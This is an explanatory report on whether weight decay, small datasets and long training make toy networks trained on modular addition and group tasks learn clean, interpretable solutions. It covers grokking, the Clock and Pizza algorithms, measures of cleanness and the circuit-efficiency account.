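# Weight decay, small datasets and long training as causes of clean solutions in toy networks

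## The training recipe and what counts as a clean solution

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes, based on its weights and internal activity as well as its answers. Many of its most complete results concern toy networks, which are very small models trained on one artificial task. The best-known task is modular addition, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists it among the early case studies. Researchers can write down in a few lines of trigonometry how a network trained on modular addition gets from question to answer, and can check that little else goes on inside, which is a more complete account than anyone has of a large language model.

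These toy networks are also trained in an unusual way. They train on a few thousand examples, thousands of times each, while weight decay steadily shrinks their weights. This recipe is a common explanation for their clean solutions. If the explanation is right, a language model, which trains on most of its text about once, may never be pushed toward clean solutions in the same way, and the toy results would be a poor guide to how it works internally. Testing the explanation requires specifying the recipe exactly and defining "clean" in a way that can be measured.

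### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again at twelve. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112. The network receives two of them, a and b, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so an experimenter can train on some, test on the rest, and know how the network behaves on all of them. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5.

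Training adjusts the weights to reduce a score called the loss. Here the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over examples. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. Confident correct answers bring the loss close to zero, but it never reaches zero because more confidence always lowers it further. Training loss is measured on the examples the network trains on, and test loss is measured on examples held back from training. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

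Very different weights can produce the same low training loss. A memorizing solution gives the right answers only on the training examples, much as a lookup table would. A generalizing solution computes the rule, so it gets unseen examples right too.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking* that a network can memorize its training examples first and generalize to unseen ones much later, an effect they called grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) with about 400,000 parameters on tables of mathematical operations, most of them arithmetic modulo 97. In their best-known run, on division with half the table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

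The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing another 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the training and test curves rose roughly together, with little or no grokking.

Later retellings oversimplify the role of weight decay in these experiments. Most of the runs used it, at a strength that was high by ordinary standards, and on the permutation task it more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other interventions. But Power and colleagues produced the famous division curve without weight decay, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. A long delay therefore does not show that a run used weight decay.

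They also plotted the output weights of some networks in two dimensions and saw recognizable structure, such as numbers lying along a circle. The structure was more apparent in networks trained with weight decay. This observation, based on looking at plots, is an early form of the claim that weight decay makes networks clean.

### The standard recipe

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the training recipe that this literature usually takes as its reference point. The task is addition modulo 113, and the training set is a random 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,830 of them. The network is a one-layer transformer with an embedding that turns each number into a list of 128 values, an attention layer that brings the two numbers together, 512 neurons, and an output stage that scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has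 no LayerNorm, a step that rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size and that most language models include in some form. Each training step uses the full training set, so a step is the same as an epoch, and training runs for 40,000 epochs. The network fits its training pairs early and generalizes after around 10,000 epochs, so it trains for roughly 30,000 more on a task it already gets right.

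The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is AdamW. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced it to fix a problem with the older optimizer Adam. The usual way to keep weights small was to add a penalty on their squared size to the loss. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, and so it also divides the penalty, with the result that weights with large gradients get off lightly. AdamW takes the shrinking out of the gradient and applies it separately, at the same rate for every weight. In the form that Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, write out, one step changes a weight w to

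(1 − ηλ) · w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the gradient, v a running average of its square, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second term lowers the loss. The first term is weight decay: it multiplies the weight by slightly less than one, whatever the data. Its strength is λ. This is how PyTorch, the software that Nanda and colleagues used, implements the step. Loshchilov and Hutter did not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so values of λ from their convention and from PyTorch's do not compare directly.

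The standard recipe sets the learning rate η = 0.001 and the weight decay λ = 1, so each step shrinks every weight by 0.1%. Cumulative decay, which is ηλ summed over all steps, measures the total effect over a run. A weight that gets no gradient ends up at its starting value times e to the minus cumulative decay. In the standard recipe cumulative decay is 40, so that factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Wang and Aitchison show that AdamW's weights are a moving average of its recent updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps. That is 1,000 steps here, so the final weights come almost entirely from gradient updates in the last few thousand epochs.

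Language-model training differs in almost every respect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default and a single epoch as common practice. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a paper on learning-rate schedules, gives the same typical λ. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training the 7-billion-parameter version of its open model family for one epoch on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The table combines that schedule with the default λ.

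| | Toy recipe (Nanda and colleagues) | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | about 3,830 number pairs | 5.93 trillion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 7B) |
| Passes through the data | 40,000 | about 1 |
| Optimizer steps | 40,000 | roughly 1.5 million |
| λ | 1 | about 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | peak of 0.0003, falling to a tenth of that |
| Shrinkage per step | 0.1% | 0.003% at the peak |
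| Training loss at the end | below 0.000001 | far from zero |

The last row follows from the data. Two numbers determine their sum, but many different words could follow a stretch of text, and no amount of training removes that uncertainty. The right-hand column describes one-pass pretraining, in which the model sees nearly every piece of text about once.

### Measuring cleanness

A clean solution is a network in which a short, explicitly stated algorithm accounts for almost all of the weights and activations. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a set of circles, using cosine and sine waves that repeat k times over the range from 0 to 112. Later layers combine the waves for the inputs a and b into waves in a + b. The score for a candidate answer c is a sum of terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and every term reaches its maximum when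 c is correct. The modulus allows 56 distinct frequencies k, and the main network in the paper relied on five, called its key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation like this is called a circuit.

Once the algorithm is known, cleanness can be measured, most simply in the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and in the main network's embedding only six of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible strength. The Gini coefficient measures this sparsity on a scale from 0, when the strength is spread evenly, to 1, when it is concentrated in few components. An embedding with five equally strong frequencies and nothing in the other 51 would score 0.91. When Nanda and colleagues trained more networks with weight decay on 40% to 90% of the pairs, the embeddings had Gini coefficients between 0.62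 and 0.80, and the matrices that turn neuron activity into answer scores had coefficients between 0.77 and 0.91.

A sparse embedding alone does not establish that the network carries out the rest of the algorithm, so researchers also measure the fraction of variance explained, which is the share of a measured quantity's variation that the algorithm reproduces. The main network assigns 113 scores to each of 12,769 questions, about 1.4 million numbers in all. A sum of five cosines, with one adjustable coefficient each, explained 95% of the variance in these scores. For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

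The remaining 5% might still affect the answers, so Nanda and colleagues removed from the scores every wave outside the key frequencies. The loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the removed part had been making the answers slightly worse. In four more networks, trained from different random starting points, they removed only the key frequencies, and the loss rose to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing. The loss is called restricted loss when only the key frequencies are kept and excluded loss when only the key frequencies are removed.

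All of these measures require a known algorithm, so they cannot be used on a network whose algorithm nobody has guessed. Most also assume that waves are the right units for describing the algorithm. Establishing that there are few leftovers requires a measure on the weights, because deleting them can only show that they do no useful work.

### Accurate but not clean

Good test results don't show that a network has learned a clean solution. In one experiment, Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, in this case half of them on average. Two of the three networks reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸, lower than the main network's, with accuracy above 99.95%. But their embeddings spread their strength over many frequencies, with Gini coefficients of only 0.25 and 0.26. The cosine formula still explained 86% and 89% of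 the variance in their scores, so they computed roughly the same thing as the main network. The researchers guess that the networks needed more epochs, or that dropout forces them to keep redundant copies of the computation.

Weight decay does not guarantee a solution that is clean on every measure either. One network trained with it on 80% of the pairs was just as accurate and had a fairly sparse output stage, with a Gini coefficient of 0.80, but the cosine formula accounted for only 63.9% of the variance in its scores. This was a single run, and the result is unexplained. The formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in both the 70% and 90% runs.

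A network can also be accurate before it is clean. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions the matrix meaningfully uses. In one network trained on modular arithmetic, the effective rank was about 48 when the network generalized and fell to about 12 with further training. The effective rank at generalization was three to five times its final value across simple feed-forward networks, and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer. The compression lagged generalization by 10,000 steps or more. These results deserve some caution because they come from a single-author preprint and low rank is a different property from Fourier sparsity.

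When Truong added LayerNorm to a transformer and changed nothing else, the share of the compression already complete at the time of generalization dropped from 0.87 to 0.25. The standard recipe leaves LayerNorm out, which may be part of the reason accuracy and cleanness arrive so close together in the reference network.

### Three questions in one claim

Generalizing late, generalizing at all and being clean are separate properties, so an experiment that reports only when test accuracy rose doesn't show whether a network is clean. The division network of Power and colleagues generalized extremely late with no weight decay, and the dropout networks generalized without becoming clean. The popular claim is that toy networks are clean because of heavy weight decay, small datasets and long training. The closest claim in Nanda and colleagues is the title of an appendix, "Both regularization and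 limited data are necessary for grokking", where regularization covers weight decay and its substitutes. That title is about delayed generalization rather than cleanness.

Testing whether weight decay causes clean solutions requires networks that generalize equally well under different values of λ, or under a different regularizer, with the Gini coefficient or variance explained measured in each. To test whether small datasets are a cause, experiments have to vary the number of training pairs, ideally up to the point where the network never trains on the same example twice. Testing the effect of long training requires measurements that continue well after accuracy has stopped changing.

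The effects of weight decay, a small dataset and long training are hard to separate because the standard recipe combines all three. A training set of only 3,830 pairs makes 40,000 epochs practical, and at a fixed λ and learning rate, doubling the epochs also doubles the cumulative decay. A network that gets cleaner with longer training may therefore be cleaner because it has undergone more weight decay. To separate these two effects, an experimenter has to lengthen the training while lowering λ to match, or switch the decay off partway through.

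## What happens inside a network that generalizes late

The cosine formula describes the standard network after training, but the training process bears more directly on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues used the formula to inspect the network throughout training, so they could see when the rule appeared, when the memorized answers went away, and how the weights were changing at the time.

### Addition on a circle

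The network stores each number as a point on a circle. With a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal steps of about 51.4 degrees, and the cosine and sine of a number's angle are its coordinates. Take 3 + 5, which is 1 modulo 7. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). Adding the numbers means adding the angles, and two identities from school trigonometry do this using the coordinates alone:

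cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

They give about 0.62 and 0.78, the coordinates of the number 1. Wrapping around at 7 needs no separate step, because a full turn of the circle ends at the same point.

The network then turns this point into a score for each candidate answer c. The score is cos(2π(a + b − c)/7), the cosine of the angle between the computed point and c's own point. The same kind of identity expands this to cos(2π(a + b)/7) · cos(2πc/7) + sin(2π(a + b)/7) · sin(2πc/7). For any given c, this is a sum of the computed point's two coordinates with fixed weights, so a single matrix can compute all the scores.

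One circle gives the right answer but only a narrow win, because neighbouring numbers have similar angles. A second circle, on which each number takes two steps instead of one (frequency 2), puts different numbers next to each other. Adding the scores widens the gap:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
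| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With a modulus of 113, the circles are more crowded, so wrong answers can score even closer to the right one. On the circle for key frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, but it scores −0.990 on the circle for frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.962 on those two circles, but −0.65 on the circle for frequency 52. The main network adds up the scores from five circles, one for each key frequency. Four additional networks, trained from other starting weights, ended up with three or four key frequencies each, and mostly different ones.

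### How closely the network follows the algorithm

Multiplying cosines is difficult for most of a neural network, which only adds up its inputs with fixed weights. The attention layer can multiply because it averages the embeddings of the two numbers using weights that depend on the numbers. The main network has four attention heads, each of which computes one such average. According to Nanda and colleagues, one head multiplies waves at frequency 35 and another at frequency 52. The other two cancel out each other's dependence on the input and only make the embeddings larger. The researchers speculate that the network uses these two heads to scale up the embeddings because weight decay keeps them small. If so, weight decay has made this part of the network slightly harder to interpret.

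So the 512 neurons apparently do the multiplying for the other three frequencies. A single frequency fits 433 of them well, and their outputs follow curves built from waves in a and b and products of those waves. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons with the fitted curves, the loss rose by only 3%. But the curves don't explain how the weights produce those outputs, so the neurons are the least well explained step of the algorithm.

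In the last and cleanest step, a single matrix turns the activity of the 512 neurons into 113 scores. It could use 113 independent directions but uses almost exactly ten, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Subtracting those ten leaves less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Keeping only the neuron activity along those ten directions halved the loss, and removing only that activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing.

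The algorithm does not explain everything in the network. The other 79 neurons do not fit a single frequency well, and the embedding contains a sixth frequency that later layers hardly use. The signals along the ten directions match pure waves in a + b closely but not exactly (93% to 98%). The algorithm also leaves out a connection that bypasses the neurons. Cutting this connection roughly triples or quadruples the loss, which still stays below one millionth. The scores still contain the slightly harmful residue outside the key frequencies.

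Long before epoch 40,000, weight decay would have erased any weight that received no gradient. So gradients from the training examples must be maintaining the weights that produce the residue, perhaps because neurons cannot multiply exactly and the useful weights also produce some by-products.

The cosine formula fits less well when the network has a second layer. In five two-layer networks, it explained 84% to 92% of the variance in the scores, and the embeddings had Gini coefficients of 0.55 to 0.68, lower than in most of the one-layer networks with the same modulus.

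### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Test accuracy is a poor guide to when the circuit forms, because memorized answers can outweigh the output of a circuit that already works. Nanda and colleagues separated the circuit from the memorized answers by taking the key frequencies of the finished network and applying them to earlier stages of its training.

Restricted loss is the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and it is low when the circuit alone is enough to produce the right answers. Excluded loss is the loss with only those frequencies removed, measured here on the training pairs. A memorizing solution should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should barely hurt it. Excluded loss is therefore low when the network relies on memorization for its training answers and high when those answers depend on the circuit.

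During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorizes the training data. Training loss and excluded loss fall, while test loss and restricted loss stay high and the Gini coefficient stays roughly flat. The network is not yet using the frequencies it will end up with.

During circuit formation, between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses hardly change. But excluded loss rises, which means that the training answers depend more and more on the key frequencies, and restricted loss starts to fall. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly. The weights do not become much sparser yet. In the four additional networks, the Gini coefficients rose only slowly during this phase.

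Test loss falls sharply only during cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Restricted loss keeps falling and excluded loss levels off. The squared weights also drop sharply, while the Gini coefficients of the embedding and the output matrix rise steeply. According to the researchers, the circuit now solves the task with smaller weights than memorization needs, so weight decay removes the memorized answers.

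Under this recipe, a weight that gets no gradient shrinks to about 1% of its size over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup, and it would have shrunk even further during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. Updates from the training pairs must therefore have maintained the memorizing weights that were still there at epoch 9,400.

So the circuit exists well before test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues also plotted accuracy over training with only the key frequencies kept, and it was higher than the network's actual accuracy. The network had learned to generalize before it removed the noise. The circuit was still incomplete at that point, though, since restricted loss kept falling throughout cleanup.

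Both measures rely on the frequencies identified in the final network, so if the network built a working circuit at another frequency and later dropped it, excluded loss would count that circuit as memorization.

These curves are weaker evidence about weight decay than about timing. Nanda and colleagues write that circuit formation "likely happens due to weight decay", because the squared weights fall while the circuit forms. But this is a correlation within a run. The squared weights would also fall if gradient descent found the circuit unaided and weight decay caused only the cleanup, by shrinking weights the network no longer needed. Settling this requires runs with different amounts of weight decay, such as the one without any, in which Nanda and colleagues saw no sign of the circuit forming.

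### The same phases with permutations

Modular addition might be a special case, since waves suit it so well. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested the account on seven mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations that one can chain together and undo. The main example, S₅, consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the result of doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

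Training used 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, with the same learning rate and λ as in the standard recipe but for 250,000 epochs, so cumulative decay is 250 instead of 40. The main network is also simpler, with no attention layer and only 128 neurons. Every reordering in the test pairs also appears in training, so the test measures whether the network can handle new combinations. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out, for the same task and split, that the network can only get these right by learning the composition rule.

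The proposed algorithm generalizes the circles. It uses a representation, which assigns each element of the group a matrix so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by multiplying the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adding up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when c is correct. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, each key frequency is one representation, and the sum is exactly twice the cosine score.

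The main S₅ network used two representations. The "sign" representation is +1 for a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices that track where the objects go. Of the 128 neurons, 119 handled the standard representation, seven handled the sign, and two were always off.

Training went through the same three phases, but more slowly. Memorization ended around epoch 2,000, circuit formation lasted until about 87,000 and cleanup until about 120,000. The squared weights peaked at the end of memorization, fell smoothly while the circuit formed and dropped sharply during cleanup. Restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of circuit formation, before test performance jumped.

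Learning at least the easiest part of the rule, the sign representation, seems to depend little on weight decay. This does not fit a simple account in which weight decay slowly turns a memorizing network into one with a clean solution. The network learned the sign at around epoch 250, before it had finished memorizing. Cumulative decay had reached only 0.25 by then, enough to shrink a weight with no gradient by about a fifth. Networks with fewer neurons also learned the sign early, including some that never generalized. However, the sign alone only narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities, and the standard representation, which the network also needs, appeared at around epoch 50,000.

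The same recipe can produce different networks because the choice of representations is partly random. Across 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, most used two representations but some used more, and which ones they used varied. In one run, test loss dropped, stalled while another representation formed at around epoch 100,000, and then dropped again.

### Where the known algorithms stop fitting

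The representation algorithm fits the weights of all these networks well. In each of the 56 networks that Chughtai and colleagues compared across the seven groups, the representations that the network used accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the embeddings. The fit to the scores is another matter:

| Group | Operations | Variance in scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic (113 and 118 elements) | modular addition | 93–99% |
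| Dihedral (118 and 122 elements) | rotations and reflections of a polygon with 59 or 61 sides | 41–68% |
| S₅ (120 elements) | reorderings of five objects | 39–85% |
| S₆ (720 elements) | reorderings of six objects | 35–66% |
| A₅ (60 elements) | even reorderings of five objects | 25–63% |

The lowest figure comes from a network that had not fully generalized, but most of the others had very low test losses. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the gap does not count against their algorithm, because neurons can only approximate matrix multiplication and by-products of the approximation end up in the scores. In the main S₅ network, where the algorithm explained 85% of the variance, removing the rest did no harm.

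The filtering tests give less consistent results across groups. Chughtai and colleagues computed restricted loss by filtering the neuron activity. In the S₅ transformers, this lowered the average loss from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁹, as expected if the removed activity were noise. In the transformers trained on addition modulo 113, it raised the average loss from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.02. That loss is still low, but the filter evidently removed some useful activity. What the formula leaves out therefore matters more for this group than for S₅, even though the formula fits this group's scores best.

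Another explanation for a poor fit is that the proposed algorithm is wrong. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for S₅ and S₆. They found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a handful of distinct values, which corresponded to cosets, sets such as "all reorderings that put object 1 in position 5". They concluded that neurons test whether the combined reordering belongs to such a set, rather than multiplying matrices. A neuron receives one value from each of the two reorderings, and the values cancel exactly when the combined reordering is in the neuron's set. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

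Both groups of researchers describe the sign neurons in much the same way. Sparse embeddings fit either account, because a function that depends only on where one object goes is also concentrated in a few representations, so sparsity in the weights did not settle which algorithm the network runs. Stander and colleagues conclude that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". Two careful teams proposed different algorithms for the same setup, which matters for any claim that a training recipe produces clean networks, because this report defines a clean network relative to a stated algorithm.

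Modular addition has more than one solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the pairs, λ = 2 and 20,000 epochs, which gives a cumulative decay of 40, the same as in the standard recipe. Some networks used the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while others used a different algorithm that they call the Pizza.

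The Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. In the example with a modulus of 7, 3 + 5 and 0 + 1 both equal 1. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of the number 4, and the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the opposite direction, so both are on the same line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock needs multiplication.

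The method works poorly for pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The scores contain an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which shrinks towards zero for such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in a network they examined closely, it got 32.8% of answers right. The full network reached 100% by combining several circles that fail on different pairs.

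That network had no working attention, because Zhong and colleagues had fixed its attention weights so that they didn't depend on the input. They then varied how much of the normal attention a network kept, and found that the solution switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. So when λ and the dataset are held fixed, architecture determines which clean solution a network finds.

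The Pizza network also shows that the wrong formula can fit well enough to mislead. When the circles were isolated one at a time, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the network's scores, but the Clock formula, which describes an algorithm the network does not use, still explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock might have concluded that the network was three-quarters clean. The unexplained one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues could be a similar case, since they report only its fit to the cosine formula, which accounted for 63.9% of the variance.

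Early in training, Pizza networks form extra circles that help with the pairs on which the main circles fail. The trained network still had three of these in its embedding despite weight decay, but removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay pruned the connections that used them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different the Clock and Pizza algorithms are. It reanalyses the same Pizza network and argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. For example, a neuron with frequency 15 and modulus 59 responds to numbers roughly four apart. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of spaced-out numbers like these, and the groups together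 single out one number. Clock and Pizza networks can share this broader algorithm and still differ in details it leaves out, such as how a − b affects the scores.

A larger problem for the recipe is that many networks fit neither algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. To count as circular, an embedding's four main components had to match pure waves almost perfectly, so some of the rejected networks may have been nearly circular. Many of the networks also had artificially weakened attention. Even so, all of them trained for 20,000 epochs on fewer than 2,800 pairs with twice the standard λ, and no one has yet worked out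 from the weights how most of them solve the task.

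## Why weight decay should favour compact solutions

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, so it cannot by itself explain why the network lost the memorized answers but kept the circuit for the rule. An explanation must also include why the training pairs stopped maintaining the memorizing weights once that circuit had formed.

### Circuit efficiency

Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its scores, which makes its answers more confident. Larger scores require larger weights, but weight decay shrinks weights, so training settles where the two effects balance. Varma, Shah and colleagues based their account of grokking on this balance in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). Their central quantity is circuit efficiency, the size of the correct outputs a circuit produces for a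 given size of weights.

The account has three premises:

- Two kinds of circuit can fit the training data, one that memorizes and one that generalizes.
- The generalizing circuit forms more slowly.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient.

If all three conditions hold, the network memorizes first. As the generalizing circuit grows, it also raises the probability of the right answer on training examples. The gradient from each example shrinks as this probability approaches one, so the gradients that maintain the memorizing weights weaken, and weight decay removes those weights.

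Varma and colleagues used a small simulation to check that the premises are sufficient. They replaced both circuits with fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength, and gave the memorizing table twice the weight norm (the square root of the summed squared weights). Each strength was the product of two numbers, which grows slowly from a small start because the gradient on each factor is proportional to the other. Test loss fell long after training loss when the generalizing table had the slower start, and together with training loss when both tables had the same start. It never fell when the generalizing table had the larger norm.

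The efficiency premise needs a separate argument because the simulation assumes it. When a training example is added, a network that already computes the rule gets it right without changing its weights, while a network that memorizes needs extra weight for it. In the forum discussion *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry describe the same intuition as reuse, where a generalizing circuit raises the correct answer's score on many examples with the same weights and a memorizing circuit uses separate weights for each.

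Memorizing therefore takes more squared weight as the number of examples grows, but generalizing does not. The numbers below illustrate the effect in an invented case where memorizing takes 0.5 units of squared weight per example and the rule takes 600 units in total, for outputs of the same size.

| Training examples | Memorizing | Generalizing | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 600 | memorizing |
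| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | neither |
| 3,830 | 1,915 | 600 | generalizing |

The penalties on the two circuits are equal at 1,200 examples, the critical dataset size in this illustration. Doubling λ doubles both penalties, so they are still equal at 1,200 examples. The theory therefore predicts that, with some weight decay and long enough training, λ affects how fast one circuit replaces the other but not which one remains.

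The premise about speed has less support. Varma and colleagues list the slow development of generalizing circuits as an open puzzle. Kaarel and Dmitry suggest that memorizing one example takes roughly one well-chosen weight, so a random starting network is already close to many memorized answers. They suggest that learning the rule, by contrast, requires many weights to work together before any of them helps much.

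### Tests of the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, with nearly the same settings as the standard recipe. They measured the efficiency of memorizing alone by training networks on random labels, which leave no rule to find. They measured the efficiency of generalizing alone by training networks on large datasets and keeping those in which the cosine formula accounted for more than 95% of the size of the scores. To give the correct answer the same score, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency also varied widely with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones.

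The theory also implies that a network should lose the rule if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on a subset of them, so the networks saw nothing new or contradictory. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same subset size for every λ they tried. Similar drops appeared on nine other tasks, in most cases at a point that did not depend on λ.

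The best evidence for the efficiency account is that a network can abandon a rule it has already learned, which we would not expect if training merely took a long time to find the rule.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues looked for this outcome, which they call semi-grokking, in 200 runs, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six runs ended at middling test accuracy, 83% in one case. Many others plateaued for millions of epochs. One network trained on 1,532 pairs remained at about 55% for ten million epochs, until its weight norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers speculate that gradient descent had found a more efficient generalizing circuit.

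At the paper's usual settings, ten million epochs amount to a cumulative decay of 10,000, 250 times that of the standard recipe. A mixture can evidently persist under that much decay, so combining heavy decay with long training does not guarantee a clean solution.

A single critical size also doesn't describe every run. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs. Networks that had already learned the rule kept the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point affects which circuits training produces.

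The theory implies that a small dataset should hinder a clean solution, contrary to the popular explanation of clean toy networks, because fewer examples can be memorized with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on between 390 and 1,494 pairs. The output of the generalizing circuit relative to the memorizing one rose smoothly with the number of pairs, over six orders of magnitude. They caution that their measure tends to count some of the memorized output as output of the generalizing circuit. A small dataset still helps to produce the delay between memorizing and generalizing.

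### How a squared penalty produces sparsity

A network can generalize while spreading its computation over many frequencies, as the dropout networks did, so the fact that generalizing is more efficient than memorizing does not by itself explain why embeddings are sparse. Weight decay seems to work against sparsity, because it acts like a penalty on squared weights. A single weight of 1 has a square of 1, while the squares of two weights of 0.5 add up to 0.5.

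The result changes when a network multiplies weights together, as it does whenever a signal passes through several layers. Suppose that an effective weight w is the product of two trained weights, u and v, and that the penalty is half the sum of their squares. Because (|u| − |v|)² is never negative,

(u² + v²)/2 ≥ |uv| = |w|

and the two sides are equal when u and v have the same size. The cheapest way to make w therefore costs |w|, not w²/2. This matters most for small weights. Removing an effective weight of 0.01 saves 0.01 under the first cost and only 0.00005 under the second. A penalty on |w| can push a slightly useful weight all the way to zero, whereas a penalty on w² leaves it small.

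With L factors, the cheapest arrangement gives every factor the size |w|^(1/L), and the total cost is (L/2)|w|^(2/L). Splitting w into two separate products of half the size then multiplies the cost by 2^(1 − 2/L):

| Number of factors | Cost of a positive w | Cost of two halves, relative to the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w²/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | w | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 w^(2/3) | 1.26 |
| 4 | 2 w^(1/2) | 1.41 |

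So the penalty favours spreading with one factor and concentration with three or more. With two factors it is neutral between them.

A rough calculation shows how this could produce a handful of key frequencies. Suppose each frequency in a network trained modulo 113 has a strength that is the product of three weights, all the frequencies in use are equally strong, and the right answer must beat the closest wrong one by a fixed amount. With a single frequency, neighbouring numbers get almost the same score, so the strength has to be very large. The weight decay penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, is then about 27 times as large as with the five key frequencies of the main network of Nanda and colleagues. Using all 56 frequencies gives a penalty about 1.4 times as large as using those five. But if each strength is the product of only two weights, using all 56 gives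 the smallest penalty, roughly half that of the five. Real networks share weights between frequencies and use many neurons for each one, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and do not predict the exact number of frequencies.

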